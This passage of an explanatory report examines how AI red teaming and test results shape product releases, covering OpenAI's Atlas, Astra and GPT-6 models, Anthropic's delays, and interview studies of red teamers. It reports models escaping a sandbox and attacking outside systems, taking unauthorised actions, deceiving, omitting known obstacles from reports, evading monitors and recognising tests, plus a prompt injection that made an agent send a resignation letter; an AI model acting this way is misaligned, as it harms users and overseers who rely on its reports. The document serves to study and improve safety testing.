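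Newer products allow more access. Notebookcheck reported that ChatGPT's cloud browser at first refused to log in to any website, but now lets users enter their passwords in a secure form after a separate model has checked the page for signs of phishing. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work in July 2026. *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a second-hand summary on news.baeke.info, reports that the product has unrestricted internet access and that OpenAI had not explained how it resists prompt injection. OpenAI may have found a better protection than the old terminal restriction, but without an explanation customers cannot judge whether the extra usefulness is worth the risk.

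### Hardening OpenAI's browser

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it came with Watch Mode and a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. In this mode, an attacker has much less to steal, and the agent can still compare prices or look up a train time, but it cannot answer the user's email.

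The clearest case of a red-team finding changing a browser agent came that December. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by rewarding successful attacks, as it later did with GPT-Red. The attacker proposed a prompt injection and sent it to a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would react. The attacker could then use the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection and try again before settling on a final version.

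In one demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, obeyed it, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The attacker could also direct the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

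A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. The two companies' experiences may be compatible, because OpenAI's attacker could read the target's private reasoning, which gave it a large advantage over outsiders.

OpenAI says a new class of attacks found in this way "prompted" a security update, which is a much firmer statement of cause than "informed". It trained a new version of the browser agent against the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and gave the new model to all Atlas users. But the announcement gave no attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

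Retraining let users keep all of the agent's functions, but the other limits remained necessary. OpenAI still advised people to use logged-out mode when a task did not need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give the agent narrow instructions. It expected prompt injection would probably never be fully solved.

Figures for a later model support that caution. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in chat. Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded far more often, at average rates of 2.94% to 3.77% across the three GPT-5.6 models, so confirmations and permissions were still needed.

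In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, for organisations, and in June extended it to personal accounts. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the setting turns off or limits features an attacker could use to extract data. Users lose Agent Mode and Deep Research, and ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests to outside sites. OpenAI presents Lockdown Mode as a response to prompt injection in general and does not credit a particular red-team finding.

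Willison welcomed the design. He has argued that data theft requires three things together: private data, content from strangers, and a way to send information out. Willison (2026) considers the last of these the easiest to remove without making the system far less useful, and notes that Lockdown Mode removes it with fixed rules that a clever prompt cannot bypass. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

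OpenAI says most people do not need Lockdown Mode. That is probably right for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals, and losing live browsing would annoy them every day. But an optional setting protects only people who know they are at risk. OpenAI also labels certain network features "Elevated Risk", so other users can at least see which features are riskier. It plans to remove the label from each feature once the safeguards are good enough.

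OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026 after months of work on prompt injection, but nothing suggests that security testing caused the closure. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described it as part of a consolidation in which OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. OpenAI moved the browser agent into its ChatGPT desktop app and, in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, promised support there for multiple tabs, downloads and account logins.

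### GPT-4o's preset voices

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in 2024, while preparing GPT-4o's voice mode. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of testing between March and June by more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. In rare cases, the model imitated the user's voice. In one of these, it shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the red teamer's.

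OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices that it had created with actors. It used those voices as examples in training and added a classifier that checks the output as the model speaks and stops the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and OpenAI warned that the classifier might cut off legitimate conversations in other languages.

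The unwanted imitations explain why OpenAI needed a check on every reply, even when nobody was trying to misuse the product. They are probably not the only reason it restricted the model to preset voices. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, its earlier speech synthesis tool, that criminals could use copied voices for fraud, so it might have required preset voices anyway. It also told the model not to sing at all during the limited first release because of copyright, but the system card does not link that ban to a particular test.

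Limiting users to preset voices made impersonation much harder, which was worth the small loss of choice. OpenAI kept the restriction when it opened the technology to outside developers in October 2024, offering them the same six preset voices that its programming interface already supported (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024).

OpenAI later relaxed the rule in stages. It began by offering custom voices only to eligible business customers, a limit it said was "to ensure safe use". Any developer who uses its programming interface can now create a voice by describing it, for example as a calm adult with an American accent, but the rules forbid imitating a named person.

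OpenAI still lets only eligible customers copy a voice from a recording, and they must also supply a recording of the speaker reading a fixed statement of consent. The service rejects the request if the voices in the two recordings do not match.

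## When do test results delay or stop a release?

A *release-blocking test* is one that a product must pass before it can launch. Companies also run many tests whose results they only record, perhaps in a system card, and a bad result doesn't delay the launch. The mail assistant's developer might record how often the assistant writes a clumsy summary, but refuse to launch it while a stranger's email can make it forward private messages.

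The company has several options after the assistant fails a test. It can ship the assistant anyway and accept the risk, or ship it with another safeguard, such as the confirmation click. It can restrict the product by leaving out the sending function or selling only to vetted customers. It can delay the launch until a repair passes a retest. If no repair works, or the repaired assistant is too annoying to use, the company can cancel the feature.

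A *staged release* gives a product to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in, as Anthropic did with its Chrome extension. Suppose 300 volunteers each use the mail assistant ten times a day. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 uses has about an 88% chance of appearing in the first week, when it can hurt only a few people. This first stage is a weaker test of security, because the volunteers are mostly honest and criminals have little reason to attack a product with 300 users.

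### Setting the limit in advance

A company can set the pass mark before a test or decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results. Suppose the mail assistant's developer promises to launch only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious emails succeed. About 3,000 independent attempts without a success would meet that standard. If two of the 3,000 succeeded, the measured rate would be only 0.07%, but the true rate could still be about 0.21%, so the assistant would fail. Without the rule, a manager due to launch the next week could easily accept 0.07% as a pass.

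Fixed limits also have a weakness, because people write them before they know what the product can do. If the red team finds a harm that no limit covers, somebody has to judge whether to delay or stop the release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the most severe risks and sets High and Critical thresholds for what a model can do in areas such as cybersecurity. OpenAI can release a model that reaches either threshold only after showing that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

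The capability half of this rule has a written definition. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The safeguards half depends on judgment, because the rule sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Since a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI has also treated problems in a model's everyday behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch.

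### Holding back Mythos and staggering GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld all Mythos-class models from the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did so partly because it considered Mythos too good at getting past cybersecurity defences. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model more capable than any it had previously made generally available.

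The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as the version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic had judged too great a cyber risk for public release. Safeguards allowed Anthropic to release Fable while restricting Mythos 5, but the public's protection then depended heavily on them. The Center for AI Safety argued that Fable could also create national security risks if people could easily jailbreak it. The US government restricted Fable.

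President Trump had issued an executive order a week before Fable came out, in which he asked developers to let the government have new models 30 days ahead of the public. Later in June, the government went further and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on June 24. According to Stan, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

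The request came out of conversations with two government offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Officials were worried about how people could misuse such a capable model. Stan does not mention a red team breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards, so the model's abilities, rather than a known safeguard failure, seem to have caused the delay.

Approving each customer keeps anonymous criminals out unless someone steals an approved account. It also shuts out legitimate businesses that haven't been approved, and it makes officials responsible for a decision that OpenAI would normally make. Approval alone doesn't improve the safeguards, so a staged release is more useful if the company spends the preview attacking the product and fixing the weaknesses it finds.

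### Why OpenAI slowed down in August

OpenAI slowed its work on new models in August 2026 for two reasons. The first was the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during hacking tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described it as an unreleased model escaping its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The second reason was Astra, which had no part in the break-in.

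OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it tightened the isolation of its research systems and had red teams attack them. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools.

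In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of testing and assessments by experts. OpenAI then paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

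The "cannot rule out" standard is useful because it lets a company act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until September 1. If it had waited for confirmation, it could have spent more than three weeks developing the model under controls meant for a less dangerous one. But a company using this standard will sometimes take precautions it didn't need.

The confirmation came from tests of Astra's capabilities. It scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and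 it broke through both.

In these tests, Astra was the attacker, so they measured the danger the safeguards would have to contain, while red teaming tested the safeguards themselves. OpenAI declared the safeguards good enough for release on September 1, when a new wave of automated attacks was still under way. The system card followed on September 3, with sections on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI may have finished the red teaming in time, but its conclusion would have been more convincing if it had waited for the red teaming to end before announcing it.

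One of the release tests came directly from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running and added bait, giving a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards used in the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests in which it was told to develop exploits, while Astra never did. This looks like a real improvement, although Astra's written reasoning also contains more frequent mentions of being tested than Sol's, so Astra may have avoided the bait because it suspected a trap.

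OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. Restricting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at launch had a commercial cost, because OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July incident. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a research project, where those safeguards did not apply. A test that only blocks the public release would not have helped, because the damage happened before there was anything to release.

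### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On September 28 OpenAI said it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

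Customers want an agent to be persistent, up to a point. If a persistent mail assistant can't open an attachment, it will try another program. But if an administrator has blocked the attachment, the same habit may lead the assistant to look for a way around the block, even with no attacker involved. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra were alignment tests, which check whether a model stays honest and within its instructions. They differ from red teaming in the usual sense, which means trying to break a product's defences.

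OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, November 17, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model does better on demanding work while writing less. It is harder to tell whether the model behaves better than GPT-6.1 Astra, because the highlights of OpenAI's safety overview compare it with GPT-6 Astra, the version customers already had, and not with the unreleased model (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

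The comparison is mixed:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | About the same |
| Reporting its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Had declined, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
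| Protection against copying by rivals | Stronger |

Only the last row shows a clear improvement. In the fifth, testing worked as intended, since OpenAI found the decline and responded before release. But Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the problem is only partly fixed. OpenAI also said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new model. Gray Swan's later tests, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on only 0.8% of ordinary tasks, are more encouraging, but they don't show how GPT-6.1 Astra would have done.

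These results suggest that OpenAI wanted GPT-6.2 Astra to be roughly as well behaved as the model already on sale, and that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. They also suggest that OpenAI weighed the results together, because a rule against any decline would also have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing a new model with the last one is a sensible minimum, but may not be enough when the new model is more capable. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming less reliable as the stakes rise.

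### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). One of the incidents involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, much as a product must pass a release-blocking test before launch.

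On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, this time six weeks, to pretraining. In this first stage of building a model, the model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Some reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), incorrectly described this as a delay to a model's release. Models already on sale were unaffected.

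Anthropic delayed training to protect its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to improve alignment. It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so it was a precaution, not the result of a failed test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

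Amodei described two other delays that did depend on test results or safeguards. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Among Anthropic's decisions, the classifier delay comes closest to a release blocked by test results. Red teaming probably contributed, since developers usually test a classifier by attacking it, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers. But Amodei's statement doesn't describe the tests or give a numerical standard, so outsiders cannot tell how far short the classifiers fell.

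Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei recommends that legislation require at least 60 days. Two weeks might be enough to catch an obvious problem, but Microsoft's and Anthropic's experience with repeated rounds of attack and repair suggests it would leave little time to fix one.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

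A company that judges its own models has a conflict of interest, and one remedy is to let outsiders see the evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses leading AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

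Anthropic wants the evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as its own staff do. It cannot publish everything, because some details would help criminals or competitors, but an evaluator can study those details and publish a conclusion. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A threshold fixed in advance is less useful if the company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on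 what it expected from future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. This is much better than hearing only from the company, but the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR can embarrass Anthropic by disagreeing with it, but Anthropic still decides whether to launch.

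### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk. Article 55 sets no attack success rate above which a developer must cancel a launch, but the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

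OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models covered by the Act. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly because its own rules can go beyond the law and do not depend on how much computing power a model used. The legal duty to test is therefore a minimum, and OpenAI based its decision about Astra on its own definition of Critical.

Amodei wants US law to go further. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that his proposal would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would also block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, which would let an outside body enforce a limit that a company now sets voluntarily.

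### How much the delays prove

The delays of 2026 are good evidence that test results can override a launch plan. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before it had a model like Astra, and later followed it even though that meant giving up a model it had planned to launch within weeks. These companies could have found less expensive ways to look careful, which suggests they don't treat safety testing only as publicity.

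Few of the delays began with red teaming. An incident led to OpenAI's training pause, capability tests led to the restrictions on Astra, and alignment tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The delay over Anthropic's weak classifiers is the most likely exception. Red teaming mattered more afterwards, when the companies had to decide whether the repaired safeguards were strong enough. This is a demanding use of red teaming, because the red team's failure to break a product then becomes a reason to release it.

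The companies still choose the limits, run most of the tests and employ most of the testers, who may feel pressure to pass a product. They can also change the rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). PC Gamer quotes the company as reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. OpenAI's framework similarly says the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported.

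The argument about rivals is reasonable up to a point, since a careful company that falls far behind has less influence over what the others do. But a limit that loosens when competitors behave badly will give the least protection when competition is fiercest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can slow down more easily than a company that is behind, so Anthropic's delays may not predict what it would do in second place.

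The evidence is also biased, because companies announce the launches they delay. If a company releases a model that should have failed, outsiders may see only another model that passed. The cases also differ in how much outsiders can check. OpenAI had published its definition of Critical before it tested Astra, and it described the results that met the definition. It has not published a comparable definition of the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the model fell short narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same standard.

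## Why do some findings change nothing?

Suppose that three days before launch, the mail assistant's red team finds that a stranger's email can make the assistant forward private messages. The safest fix is to remove the sending function, but the company has already advertised it. The launch manager may decide that the attack is unlikely, promise a fix later, or ask the testers to try something else. Any of these choices leaves customers no safer, even though the red team has done its job.

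Companies rarely describe in public how they decide whether to act on a finding, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or did closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered daily routines, tools, relations with colleagues and stress.

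The participants' average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers with no product to launch. Ren and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others, which may have brought in people with similar complaints. They also relied on testers' accounts of what managers did and why. A study like this can show that something happens and suggest why, but it can't show how common it is.

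### Findings that arrive too late

Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described some that began just before public release. By then, fixing a deep flaw is expensive and may delay the launch. These counts reflect only when red teaming began. Only a few participants described managers who resisted its findings.

One tester from an outside firm helped attack a weather-prediction system. His team got in through a backdoor, paused the sensors connected to the AI, and fabricated entertaining news of weather disasters. The leaders at first thought this might make good publicity on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to repair it.

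The leaders had a real problem, because fixing the backdoor would have meant redesigning a finished system. But they could stop only their own red team, and a criminal could still have used the backdoor.

Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. If testers follow a hint like that, a clean result is not evidence about the product.

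A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup had more leverage. Her team's early results fell short of Apple's App Store standard, which put pressure on the app's maker. Colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides, but the director couldn't simply ignore a standard that Apple enforced.

### Testing to the regulator's minimum

Some organisations test only for what a regulator might punish. An outside expert who red-teamed a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor public opinion. He then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use any of the terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of banned keywords to check a bot that comments on users' posts, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list.

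A keyword list makes it easy to divide the work and demonstrate compliance. But the bot would pass even if it gave a teenager dangerous dieting advice, as long as it used words that weren't on the list. Snap's bounty hunters got past its image filters similarly, by avoiding the words the filters recognised.

Ren and colleagues call this attitude "mediocracy", meaning that the organisation deals with the worst cases but does not aim for safety. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company would not be the least compliant firm on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least". She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single it out, and that the safest product would give customers a worse experience. Her remark may not reflect company policy, but the same incentive exists wherever regulators punish only the worst offenders.

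Not every organisation in the study behaved this way. When people testing an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, its developers offered to meet them in person and arranged for a human counsellor to follow up.

### Testers who think like the developers

Red teamers can also miss new problems because they know the developers too well. One participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the flaws that the training method suggests. They then run into the defences those colleagues prepared, and become less creative.

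Managers can limit which attacks a red team tries. An expert who tested a government chatbot said a manager told the team to use their imaginations and avoid any successful method already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. Blue teams run regression tests because that assumption is risky.

The evidence for this obstacle is weaker than for the others. The participant who described the effect of familiarity was a university researcher, and Ren and colleagues did not compare what close and distant testers found. The effect is still plausible, because a company's own staff often share blind spots.

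### Six testers against seventeen engineers

In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A blue team may need to be larger, since repairing a product usually takes more work than breaking it. The difference in seniority is more worrying, because an intern will find it hard to tell a senior engineer that the design is wrong. A tester from the government project said that the red team faced social pressure throughout internal testing and that the boss had implied they should not be too harsh on the blue team.

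Some organisations in the study had no clear division between red and blue teams. One participant researched new threats, designed and ran attacks, analysed the results, and recommended improvements to other departments. At the clothing and makeup company, colleagues each attacked a different part of the app and then worked out where and how to fix it.

Merging the testing and repair roles can speed up repairs, because the person who found a fault already understands it. Ren and colleagues attribute the practice partly to tight resources and partly to the constant changes that generative AI requires. But testers who must also suggest a repair may come to prefer faults that are easy to fix, and they have little reason to attack their own work. Microsoft keeps the two jobs separate.

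Of the 15 people in the main interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on them. Participants complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly and did not fit their work well. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, which draws on a review of 23 resources and tools, warns that a tool built for one threat can mislead a team worried about another. For example, a tool that tricks an AI office assistant into emailing out confidential information won't fully reveal the risk that the assistant will destroy digital infrastructure on its own.

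The tester on the government project did find a use for AI. He had ChatGPT reword pieces of misinformation in many ways, and his team used the results to attack the system. Once his colleagues adopted the method, the red team began to lead the exercises.

Distrust of AI tools may already be fading. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains cybersecurity staff, found that 61% of practitioners now use AI in red-team work, up from a minority a year earlier. Its survey covers cybersecurity in general, but OpenAI's success with GPT-Red suggests the same. Better tools will help a small team find more flaws, but managers can still ignore those flaws.

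### The strain on testers

Red teamers may spend their days producing and labelling violent or pornographic material. Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support, and one participant said testers had to look after their own mental health. Another said her team gradually gave the work on AI-generated pornography to women. Men who disliked it had moved to other work or left, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. Her account covers only one company, but it shows how unpleasant work can fall to people with little power to refuse it.

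*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming carries a risk that content moderation doesn't, because red teamers help to create the material, perhaps by writing as a white supremacist would, whereas moderators look at what others have made. It cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman and showed signs of stress even though they knew she didn't exist. Their reactions were weaker when she communicated only by text, which is closer to most red teaming of chatbots.

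American testers have also described the strain. Pendse and colleagues quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". At DEF CON in 2024, four red teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" But the people who attacked Anthropic's models for its 2022 study felt positive about their tasks, so the burden probably depends on the material, the hours and the support.

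In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or red-team content and interviewed 22. They found failures of workplace support and barriers to career growth. Only nine survey respondents did any red teaming, so the results mostly reflect other kinds of content work. If red teamers face the same barriers, experienced ones will leave, and companies will end up with junior teams like those in the Chinese study.

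Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should be responsible for reducing this harm, as they are for other workplace hazards. They look for useful practices in professions with similar demands, such as acting, conflict photography and mental health care.

### Does the same happen elsewhere?

*Organization Matters* covers only China, where companies and regulators may behave differently. For comparison, *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* draws on 26 interviews, many from 2023. One security practitioner feared that red teaming could be "kind of a waste of time" because developers had no process for acting on the results. An expert in auditing algorithms, who had tested a model as a contractor, said the developers talked about updating their safety filters and perhaps their content policy. He never learned whether they did either, and companies rarely told outside testers what they had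 fixed.

Confidentiality agreements can keep findings from the people who could fix the problem. Developers use these agreements to show unfinished models to outsiders safely. But some contractors chose not to discuss a safety problem with the company because they wanted to be free to speak or write about it publicly later.

The interviewees also described obstacles that arise even without a hostile manager. One practitioner explained that a single bad output rarely changes a policy, because colleagues push back and want more evidence. Staff then have to look for similar cases, decide what kind of harm they represent, and measure it. The company takes longer to measure and fix harms it considers less urgent. Another practitioner, who trained models, could change the training data but not how customers used or further trained the finished model. She thought the people who knew how to reduce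 harm were often far from those with the power to do it.

Rigged tests also happen outside China. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* mentions organisations that took certain machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing result.

Employees have less freedom than contractors. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues warn that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, or to raise concerns publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement. All four authors work for Microsoft's research arm, but their essay presents no new data and uses no internal information.

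Researchers have trouble getting industry testers to talk. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries about the collections of test prompts they had made or used. They invited 16 people from industry, and only three agreed. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, including the only participants from Germany and Spain. Evidence from inside European companies is therefore especially scarce.

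OpenAI, the best-documented American company, has acted on some warnings and dismissed others. It quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it overruled some of its testers before a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Late testing and poor feedback therefore seem to be general problems, while long lists of politically sensitive words are probably more typical of China.

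### What companies could change

Ren and colleagues want red teams involved throughout development, when changing the design is cheaper and testers seem less disruptive. But most practitioners in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* thought red teaming worked best after other checks and before release. One explained that the product's purpose and setting are clear by then. Another ran full red-team exercises only for major releases, because testing every small change would cost too much and slow experiments.

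A company could do both by reviewing the design early and attacking the product later. The mail assistant's developers can decide in an hour, before writing any code, whether it should send mail without asking, but they need a working filter to test whether it catches disguised instructions. An early review might also have caught the architectural flaw in the weather system, although Ren and colleagues did not test whether earlier involvement leads to more repairs.

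The researchers also recommend research with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, participants gave vague answers, such as teenagers or the platform's consumers. Talking to users can change how seriously a company takes a finding. One participant's team surveyed elderly people and found that those who had received false information through an AI weather or disaster service were unlikely to trust it again. A tester looking only for security breaches might have rated a false storm warning as minor.

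CSET suggests adding beta tests, a form of staged release, so that red teamers can learn how people really behave. The volunteers who test the product may also be freer than employees to complain in public.

Independent reporting lines address pressure from managers more directly. In several of the Chinese cases, the testers answered to people who seemed to want a quiet launch. A red team could instead report to an executive who has no launch deadline. That executive would still work for the company, so one practitioner in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* proposed paying some testers with public or charitable money. The case for separate reporting is strong in principle, but these interview studies don't compare companies with and without it.

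A red team's findings would be hardest to ignore if the team could block a launch. But that authority would also make the team more like an auditor, and developers might be less open with it. A junior tester with a personal veto would face even more pressure than the six in the government project.

A better approach is to agree in advance which test failures will block a release, so that no individual tester has to stop the launch. If the red team finds a serious problem that those tests don't cover, a named executive should have to order a repair or accept the risk in writing. Some executives will accept too much risk, but there will be a record that they knew about it.

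Clearer reports would help that executive decide. For work they presented at DEF CON in 2026, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners. The practitioners agreed that a report should describe the threat model, the methods and the harms found, and give the developer information that helps reduce those harms. Clearer reports can prevent misunderstanding, but they probably wouldn't have helped the weather project, whose leaders seem to have understood their testers.

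### How close should a red team be to the product?

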